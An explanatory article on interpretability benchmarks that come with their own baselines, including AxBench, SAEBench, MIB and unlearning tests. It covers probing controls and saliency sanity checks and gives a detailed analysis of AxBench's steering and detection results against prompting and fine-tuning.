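# Interpretability and safety benchmarks with built-in baselines

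## What a benchmark with built-in baselines is

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers score different methods to compare them. A baseline is an existing or simple method that they run on the same task as a new one, to see whether the new one is better. Some benchmark creators release only the test and leave the choice of baselines to its users. Others also run a set of baselines themselves and release it with the test, as a built-in baseline suite.

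*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering methods, which change what a language model writes by altering its internal computation while it runs. On its scale from 0 to 2, ReFT-r1, a steering method introduced in the same paper, scored 0.54. That score is hard to interpret alone, because most readers don't know whether 2 is within reach. The paper also reports scores for two alternatives. Asking for the desired content in the prompt scored 0.89, and steering with sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, scored 0.17. Reporting only the comparison with sparse autoencoders would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone choosing a method to use.

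### The methods under test

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds its own result to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The numbers these parts produce for a given text are the model's activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

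Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In the plainest version the researcher picks a direction $w$ in the space of activations and adds a multiple of it to the activation $h$ at each token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering a model to dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge requires a $w$ that represents the bridge. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) computes $w$ as the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns $w$ from labelled examples, so that $h \cdot w$ is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Either direction can be used for both detection and steering.

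A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

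Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained have about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and SAEs in the literature usually have 20 to 200 active features per token. A language model then labels each feature from texts that activate it. People choose features for steering by their labels, so a bad label can keep a good feature from being used well.

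A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given task. A common example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a claimed circuit, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on the sentence while overwriting everything outside the circuit with values from a slightly different sentence, in which a third name replaces the second "John". If the model still prefers "Mary" about as strongly as before, the circuit accounts for the behaviour. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under such an intervention.

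The most uncomfortable baselines are the more ordinary ways engineers change a model. Prompting changes only the input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 32,000 numbers instead of four million.

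Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Karvonen and colleagues include a small test of it. They find SAE features that fire often on hazardous-biology text and rarely on ordinary text, and force those features to negative values whenever they activate. Then they count how many questions the model still gets right on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice set about dangerous biology. The score includes only settings that keep accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history. A model that answers incorrectly may still contain the knowledge and merely fail to produce it. A relearning attack checks for this by fine-tuning the model briefly to see whether the knowledge comes back.

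### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark with built-in baselines has six parts: a task, data, a metric, models, baselines, and rules for submission. Changing any of them can change how methods rank, so readers need to know all six to interpret a score.

A benchmark's task determines what counts as success, so choosing one involves a judgment. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what should matter to a field. Their claim is that interpretability methods should locate mechanisms precisely and pass a causal test. They chose two heavily studied tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and two-digit arithmetic, and two that researchers had mostly left alone, multiple-choice questions about colours and about grade-school science. They worried that working on the same few tasks would produce methods that do well only on those tasks.

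The suites differ a lot in their data. Wu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write texts that express each of 500 concepts, and they give every method 144 training examples per concept. Mueller and colleagues divide their data into a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick trials, and a private test set that only the organisers can score against. In the Mary-and-John task, the private sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so a method that relies on particular names should do worse on them. That task has 1,000 private test items, while the colour questions have 50, so each one is two per cent of the test.

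A metric turns behaviour into a number. AxBench uses a language model as a judge, which gives each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept gets zero. Karvonen and colleagues use eight metrics and don't combine them, because they consider any weighting arbitrary. This is probably right for SAEs, which people use for quite different purposes, but it lets an author advertise whichever of the eight looks best.

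All three interpretability suites run on small open models, because the methods have to read and overwrite activations. Wu and colleagues use two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, largely because SAEs for them already existed. MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B. Looking for the mechanism behind a task only makes sense if the model can do the task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but only 3% of the science questions, so MIB's circuit results include it only for the sentences. Which method does best can also depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, a design that learns features at several levels of detail, beat other designs at removing an unwanted concept on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, but had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

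Controls belong with the baselines. A control is a deliberately empty comparison that shows what score the metric gives when there is nothing to find. Mueller and colleagues build random circuits by giving every connection in the model a random importance and averaging the results over three draws. Karvonen and colleagues train SAEs on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing. Some suites also include a reference method with access to supervision that the other methods lack, which gives an idea of how high a score could reasonably go.

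Submission rules set what entrants must submit and what they may tune. In AxBench, each method's steering strength is chosen using half of the test instructions, and the method is scored on the other half. Entrants to MIB's circuit track upload either nine circuits of increasing size or one file of importance scores, which the organisers use to construct the nine circuits. SAEBench has essentially no entry procedure. Anyone can run its evaluations, which take about 110 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup.

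The three interpretability suites appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The table lists them beside the benchmarks for machine unlearning.

| Suite | What it tests | Baselines and controls |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Detecting a named concept in a text; steering a model to express it | Prompting; full fine-tuning, LoRA and a related method, LoReFT; DiffMean, linear probes and other learned directions; SAEs; a classifier that only counts words |
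| SAEBench | The quality of SAEs, on eight metrics | Principal components (the directions along which activations vary most); single entries of the residual stream; MLP neurons; SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model |
| MIB, circuit track | Whether a method finds the components and connections that carry out a task | Random circuits; overwriting connections one at a time; fast approximations of that procedure; learned masks |
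| MIB, causal variable track | Whether a method finds where a model stores a stated variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition | The whole activation vector; its single entries; principal components; SAE features; a supervised search for the right directions |
| Machine unlearning benchmarks | Whether a model behaves as if it had never learned certain data, and keeps its other abilities | Existing unlearning methods; where someone can afford to train one, a model that never saw the data |

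### Three degrees of "built in"

The term "built-in" has stronger and weaker senses. In the weakest, the benchmark's paper includes a table of baseline scores, and later authors copy the numbers and add a row for their new method without rerunning the baselines. The copied scores are then frozen baselines, meaning scores taken from an earlier paper instead of run again under present conditions. If the new authors use a different judge or a different version of the model, the rows no longer measure the same thing, and the table doesn't show this.

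Runnable baseline code is much better. Wu and colleagues released their code, data and trained directions, and Karvonen and colleagues released theirs together with more than 200 SAEs. With the code, an author can run DiffMean or prompting on a new model, under the same judge as the new method, and get a valid comparison. The obstacle is compute, which limits even the people who build the suites. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only the first 20 of their 500 concepts, and only on the smaller Gemma. Mueller and colleagues could not run the exact version of their patching baseline on the larger models, so that row of their results is mostly blank.

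A leaderboard goes further, because it shows every entry beside the baselines and the organisers do the scoring. MIB has one for each track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task built on MIB that received ten methods from four teams. It lists the circuit entries directly under the original baselines, all scored on the private test set. Even so, one team's ensemble methods have scores for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

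None of these arrangements forces authors to report the comparison. Anyone can use AxBench's concepts and leave prompting out of the results, or develop a method on MIB's public test set and never upload it. A suite makes the comparison easy to run, so authors can't excuse leaving it out as too much work. Pressure to report it has to come from reviewers who ask for the missing comparison and readers who discount papers without it.

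Shared baselines do help when researchers dispute a result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench when they select and label the features with their own supervised procedure. Because the baselines are on one scale, a reader can see that this would still leave SAEs well behind prompting, since LoRA scored 0.62 and prompting 0.89 in Wu and colleagues' results.

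## Choosing which baselines a suite must contain

A baseline belongs in a suite if it could refute a claim that people will make with the suite's scores. AxBench showed that a method can beat sparse autoencoders without being the best choice for controlling a model. A sensible way to choose baselines is to list the claims that papers will probably make, then find the simplest alternative that would refute each one by scoring just as well.

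### Controlling a model and finding a concept

A claim that a method is useful for controlling models should be tested against prompting and fine-tuning, because people would otherwise use those. If the method does better, engineers have a reason to adopt it, at least for models and requests like those in the test. This result doesn't show how the model works, since a direction can push text towards a topic without being the one the model itself uses for that topic. If the method does worse, most users should just write a prompt. Some may still want the method because, as Wu and colleagues note, people can get round prompting and fine-tuning with jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a model's instructions), and neither is easy to interpret. But an author whose main claim is about jailbreaks should test both the method and prompting against them.

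A suite that tests whether methods can detect a concept should include a linear probe and DiffMean, which are hard to beat. AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DiffMean averaged 0.942 and the probe 0.940, and no other method did significantly better. A method that scores below these baselines isn't worth using to detect concepts that someone can already describe and label. It might still be worth using to discover concepts that nobody has thought of, which neither baseline can do.

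Outperforming other methods at detecting a concept doesn't show that the model uses the concept, or that the detected direction will control the model's behavior. The probe that scored 0.940 at detecting concepts scored only 0.098 out of 2 at steering, below even the SAEs. A suite used to support claims about both detection and steering needs baselines for each.

### Controls for the metric

If a metric gives high scores to everything, a method can beat all its rivals and still have found nothing. Controls check for this, and two well-known ones are older than any of the current suites.

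The earlier work on probes ran into a simple problem. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) may do well because the model's activations represent parts of speech, or because the probe recognises each word and remembers its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memory alone could go. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They called this a control task. Knowing English doesn't help with it, so a probe can only do well by identifying words and memorising their tags. They then defined

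$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their probes read the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

$$\text{linear: } 97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0 \qquad\quad \text{network: } 97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$$

The network was 0.1 points better at the real task and 21.6 points better at memorising meaningless labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, because control accuracy fell to 80.6% while accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the usual way of restraining such probes, but it didn't help.

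Hewitt and Liang also used a second control, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe got 96.3% of the real tags right on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer was therefore relying much less on recognising words. Accuracy alone would suggest that training the layers added almost nothing.

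High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised words. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes it to mean that nobody can tell why the probe succeeded. That seems right, and it is a weaker conclusion than that the information is absent. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. In their view, probing should estimate how much information the activations carry about the labels, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

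Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their own approach, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model, because the model's activations for a sentence carry exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Most people want to know how easy that information is to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues say they know of no rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

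*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found a problem with control tasks in its experiments. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, got 74.48% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests had ranked it the most selective. The paper suggests that the activations themselves may help with the random tags, so control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, and argues that this avoids the careful tuning that selectivity (real-task accuracy minus control-task accuracy) requires. For a suite, the safest choice is probably to report both accuracies side by side and leave the subtraction to the reader.

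The other early control comes from image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all by replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the prediction, changed substantially. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model, so such maps can look convincing and still be useless for debugging.

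In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that whether a method passes the check depends on the images. If a picture shows one digit on a blank background, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. So they built tasks where the correct map had to highlight a particular place. In one, each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp then gave clearly different maps for trained and random models, and it highlighted the right object. A method can therefore fail a control because of the data, so a suite should run its controls on more than one task. However, once plain gradients and Guided BackProp both pass, the check can't help choose between them.

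One random model gives one number, and another draw would give a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a dead fish whose brain scans seemed to respond to photographs of people, recommends running the whole method on $B$ random models and computing

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the method's score on the trained model and $T_b$ its score on random model $b$. With 20 random models the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 draws are enough to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. This is presumably because a random network still passes on which words it received, and the words reveal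 a lot about sentiment.

The weights a control should randomise depend on the claim being tested. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. If the claim is that the later layers build up a representation, the control should keep the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomise only the layers after them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for probes that predict the latitude and longitude of place names from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, compared with about 38% after the random layers. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model does add something. If the only baseline had been guessing, the layers would have seemed responsible for geographic information that the embeddings already contained.

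The same reasoning applies to any shortcut the builder suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning recovers the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by inferring an activation's position. The paper's control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat those trained on the shuffled labels, by 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

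A method should at least beat its control, but doing so shows only that the score depends on something the control removed. When the control does about as well as the method, the metric can't support the claim, though the method may still do something useful that a better metric would detect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with features largely fixed at random values scored about as well as ordinary SAEs.

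### Easy data

A suite also needs a baseline too crude to solve the intended problem, to check whether the data contain shortcuts to the answer. For text this is usually a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. On AxBench it reached a detection AUROC of 0.914, not far below DiffMean. When the scores are that close, the test can hardly separate methods that detect a concept from methods that detect its vocabulary, though the better methods may not rely on vocabulary. A poor bag-of-words score doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as the length of the text.

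Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. They estimated how much information each carries about parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT carried more in only five, and by less than 9% in each. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a system can do well on this task without using the rest of the sentence. They concluded that part-of-speech labeling isn't a very informative task for probing.

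### The best possible score

Showing that a method is close to the best possible result requires an upper reference, which is the score a successful method would get. In machine unlearning, this is the score of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Interpretability rarely has an equivalent for real models because nobody knows their true features or circuits, so researchers build artificial cases where these are known.

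Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE on these activations and counted how many of the 3,200 directions each one recovered. In the simpler version, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 directions, although it still captured about 67% of the variation in the activations. Without TopK's result, a reader might think the task was impossible. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four types captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

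A method that falls far short of an upper reference has room to improve but may still be the best available, while one that matches it has little left to gain on that test. Neither result carries over automatically from artificial data to real models. Korznikov and colleagues assumed that activations are sums of a few directions out of many, which is the theory behind SAEs, and real activations may not be like that.

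### What each method gets to see

Baselines differ in what information they have, and one ranked table can hide this. AxBench's SAE row is the clearest case. Wu and colleagues first used the SAE feature whose written description matched the concept. It scored 0.695 at detection, far behind DiffMean's 0.942. DiffMean, however, had labelled examples to learn from. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to pick the best SAE feature, the same SAEs scored 0.917. Most of the original gap came from access to labels. (At steering the labels didn't help, and the score went from 0.165 to 0.157.)

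Wu and colleagues included both versions, which is what allows readers to see this. A suite can make it more obvious by grouping the rows by access. Here are some of their detection scores in that arrangement:

| What the method has for each concept | Method and mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| A written description; reads the text | Prompted language model, 0.929 |
| A written description; reads activations | SAE feature chosen by its description, 0.695 |
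| Training examples, without contrasting those that have the concept with those that lack it; reads activations | Principal components, 0.652; principal components of differences between random pairs of activations, 0.712 |
| Labelled training examples; reads activations | DiffMean, 0.942; linear probe, 0.940; SAE feature chosen with the labels, 0.917 |

Comparisons within a group show how good the methods are, while comparisons between groups answer practical questions, such as whether it's worth collecting labelled examples. Both are useful, as long as authors don't present a win between groups as a win within one. The prompted language model is a separate model that reads the text, so its score is not evidence of what is in Gemma's activations.

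A baseline with access to the text matters even more when researchers claim that a method reveals what is happening inside a model. Several recent methods feed one language model's activations into a second model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) added a baseline that gave the verbalizer the original text and the question, but no activations. The questions were factual, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two verbalization methods and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64. On Ministral 8B, the better method scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.68.

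These results show that the questions don't require information beyond the text, though the activations may still contain some. Li and colleagues mostly blame the datasets. They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the better method on most question types, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text. When they designed questions on which the two models' knowledge differed, the verbalizer often answered from its own.

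The table below lists the minimum baselines for each claim and the comparison authors are most likely to omit. It assumes that every baseline either has the same information as the method under test or appears in a separate group in the suite's results.

| Claim | Minimum baselines or controls | Typical omission |
|---|---|---|
| The method is useful for controlling models | Prompting; fine-tuning | Both, when authors compare steering methods only with each other |
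| The method finds a named concept | Linear probe; DiffMean | A version of the rival method that also gets the labels |
| The method reveals something that the text doesn't | The same question answered from the text alone | The text-only baseline |
| The metric measures something the model learned | Random features, random labels or randomly initialised models, with several draws | Any control stronger than guessing |
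| The data are not trivially easy | Bag-of-words classifier; fixed word vectors | The crude baseline, because it isn't a serious competitor |
| The result is close to the best possible | A model retrained without the data; an artificial case with a known answer | The upper reference, with the highest score in the table standing in for it |

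## Testing a steering method against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because earlier steering benchmarks covered few methods on small or narrow tasks, and none they knew of compared steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. Christopher Potts, a co-author, later wrote in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that the team made it "on a shoestring budget in just a few months". Several of AxBench's limits come from that budget.

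### Where the concepts and texts come from

AxBench starts from a list of concepts in plain English. Wu and colleagues sampled these from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. They used its lists for GemmaScope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions. Some are specific, such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Others, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", are broad enough to fit almost any text.

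The suite covers layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma (2B) and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one (9B). Each of these four settings has its own sample of 500 concepts, so a difference in scores between layers may not come from the layers themselves. Prompting doesn't involve a particular layer, yet on the 2B model it scored 0.698 in the layer-10 setting and 0.731 in the layer-20 setting. A gap of about 0.03 between two layers can therefore come from the choice of concepts and from chance.

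For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 positive training examples. Each one answers an ordinary instruction, such as a question about why some people prefer private schools, while working in the concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's description. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions, and the same negatives are reused for many concepts to save money. Because the positive and negative examples come from different models, a method could partly learn to tell GPT-4o mini's prose from Gemma's.

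The detection test uses about 72 further texts per concept, including hard negatives. To make the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini lists up to ten words related to the concept, finds those with an unrelated second meaning, and writes texts that use them in that other sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money. A method that only reacts to the word "bank" should get this text wrong. The training data contain no hard negatives.

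### What each method does with the examples

DiffMean needs only two averages:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ contains the activations at every token of the positive texts, and $H^-$ those at every token of the negative texts. Wu and colleagues rescale $w$ to length 1. To detect the concept, they score a token with activation $h$ as $h \cdot w$, and to steer, they add $\alpha w$ at every token (activation addition). Because the averages include tokens unrelated to the concept, $w$ also reflects any general difference in style between the two sets of texts.

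ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) learns a single direction $w$ that has to work for both detection and steering. It first scores each token $i$ of a text:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the method then adds $w$ to every token's activation, with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}(a)} a_j\Big)\, w$$

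Training looks for the $w$ that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$-\sum_{t} \log P_w(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}(a)} |a_i|$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $P_w$ is the model's probability with the addition in place. The language-modelling term on the left is the usual fine-tuning objective, which favours a $w$ that makes the example answers more likely. The term on the right penalises scores outside the top $k$, so that $w$ responds to only a few tokens, as a detector should. The method has no labels showing which tokens express the concept, so Wu and colleagues call it weakly supervised. When they test ReFT-r1, they steer with $h + \alpha w$, as with DiffMean.

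AxBench also includes a supervised steering vector, which learns $w$ from the language-modelling term alone. It had the lowest steering score in the suite, 0.026. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together, as ReFT-r1 does, may be the key to progress. The comparison is limited evidence for this, because the supervised steering vector is the only learned direction they didn't rescale to length 1. They found it hard to steer with after rescaling. They add it at full length in training but multiply it by a separately chosen strength in testing. One of the paper's sample answers from this method is gibberish, so the low score may partly reflect that mismatch.

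The SAEs are not trained on the examples. For each concept, Wu and colleagues take the feature whose description supplied the concept, use its encoder weights for detection, and steer by adding its decoder direction. They also tried clamping, the method Anthropic's researchers generally use, which sets the feature to a fixed value. Clamping averaged 0.088 and addition averaged 0.165, so the main results show SAEs with the better method.

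For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept even where it seems out of place, with examples if they help. This prompt goes before the instruction. This design is sensible because a baseline should show what a competent user could achieve without much effort.

The three fine-tuning baselines train only on the positive examples. Unlike full fine-tuning and LoRA, LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a low-rank edit to the activations, which makes it similar to steering. Its main differences from ReFT-r1 are that it can use several directions per layer and that the paper's settings list four layers for it, while the steering methods work at one. If LoReFT counts as steering, then steering did rather well on AxBench.

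### How an answer becomes a score

The steering test takes ten random instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of instructions for testing chat models. Steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly ruins the text, so Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths. Each strength $\alpha$ is a multiple of the highest score that the direction reaches on the detection texts, which puts directions with very different typical scores on a similar scale. Gemma answers every instruction at every strength in at most 128 tokens, giving 140 answers per concept for each steering method. Wu and colleagues use five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the score.

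Using the same five instructions to choose the steering strength and to score the method would give the method credit for lucky answers. The split prevents this, but with only five answers per strength, the chosen strength will often not be the best one. Prompting and fine-tuning avoid this problem because they have no strength to choose, but they also don't get a setting tuned separately for each concept.

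GPT-4o mini rates each answer three times, with separate prompts for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and has to explain each rating before giving it. A single overall rating didn't work, because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well with disconnected words about the right topics. The prompt for the instruction rating tells the judge to consider only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is, so a method that made Gemma's answers less accurate would not lose points for it.

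With ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$ for the concept, the instruction and fluency, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give

$$S = \frac{3}{0.5 + 1 + 1} = 1.2$$

while the ordinary average would be 1.33. The ratings can only be 0, 1 or 2, so an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every answer that doesn't score 0 scores at least 1, which means that the share of answers above 0 can't be higher than the average score. The SAEs' average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83.5% of their answers got a 0 on at least one rating. For ReFT-r1 at least 45.7% did, and for prompting at least 10.6%.

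In the paper's sample answers, the instruction is to explain natural selection, and the concept is positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compares evolution to an artist patiently working on a sculpture, then explains how the shapes of birds' beaks change. It gets 1 for the concept and 2 each for instruction and fluency, so its overall score is 1.5. The SAE answer describes natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. It gets 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. Its overall score is 1.2, which a human reader might think is too high.

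### The steering results

These are the steering scores in each setting:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
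| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT score about the same, and ReFT-r1 is close behind at layer 10. From the 2B to the 9B model, prompting's score rises by about 0.35 and LoReFT's by about 0.06, while ReFT-r1's falls slightly. This is presumably because larger models are better at following instructions, and ReFT-r1 doesn't benefit from that ability. If so, the gap should be at least as wide on models larger than 9B, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

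The paper's abstract describes ReFT-r1 as competitive on both detection and steering. For steering, that is fair for the 2B model at layer 10 but hard to defend for the 9B model at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 and prompting scored 1.072. ReFT-r1 clearly outperformed the other one-direction steering methods, reaching the highest concept rating among them at any given instruction rating.

Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts and only the 2B model, so its average shouldn't be ranked against the others. In the lay summary on the conference's website, Wu and colleagues describe "full model retraining" as close behind prompting. The results support this only for the 2B model on those 20 concepts. There are no full fine-tuning results for the larger model, where prompting outperformed every other method.

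The decoding settings may also have lowered the steering methods' scores. Wu and colleagues sample answers at the default temperature, without the repetition penalties that many steering papers use. They argue that this matches how people normally use a model, and it does make the comparison with prompting realistic. But strong steering often makes models repeat themselves, so a steering method that works well with a repetition penalty could score badly here. Anyone who would deploy the method with a penalty should test every baseline with it too.

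Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to Neuronpedia's feature descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A wrong description hurts only the SAEs. If a feature responds to legal disclaimers but its description is "formal language", GPT-4o mini writes texts in formal language, and DiffMean or LoRA learns formal language without difficulty, while the SAE still has a feature for legal disclaimers. Drawing the concepts from SAE features does give the SAEs one advantage, since every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. Jørgensen and Hansen later studied the labeling problem using a different way of choosing and describing features.

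### Why the bag-of-words score is a warning

The best detection scores are much closer together. ReFT-r1 averaged an AUROC of 0.938, about the same as DiffMean and the linear probe, and the bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.914. In some settings the bag-of-words classifier beat more sophisticated methods. On the 9B model at layer 31 it scored 0.912, compared with 0.869 for ReFT-r1. On the 2B model at layer 20 it scored 0.931, compared with 0.921 for GPT-4o mini, which read the texts and rated them for the concept.

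The classifier uses only word counts, and Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in text that language models generate. These biases could have a few sources. GPT-4o mini probably uses much the same vocabulary each time it has to include a given concept, whereas human authors would vary more. The ordinary negatives come from Gemma, which phrases things differently. And many of the concepts are about particular words, so counting words is close to the right way to detect them.

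All three would help the other methods as well. DiffMean may therefore have scored 0.942 partly by recognising GPT-4o mini's habits, and a user who wants to find the concept in emails or court records should expect a lower score. Wu and colleagues made the test more realistic in one way by adding 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, though two unsupervised ones got much worse. This shows how well the methods detect rare concepts, but it doesn't remove the vocabulary problem, because most texts about something else are easy to reject by their words.

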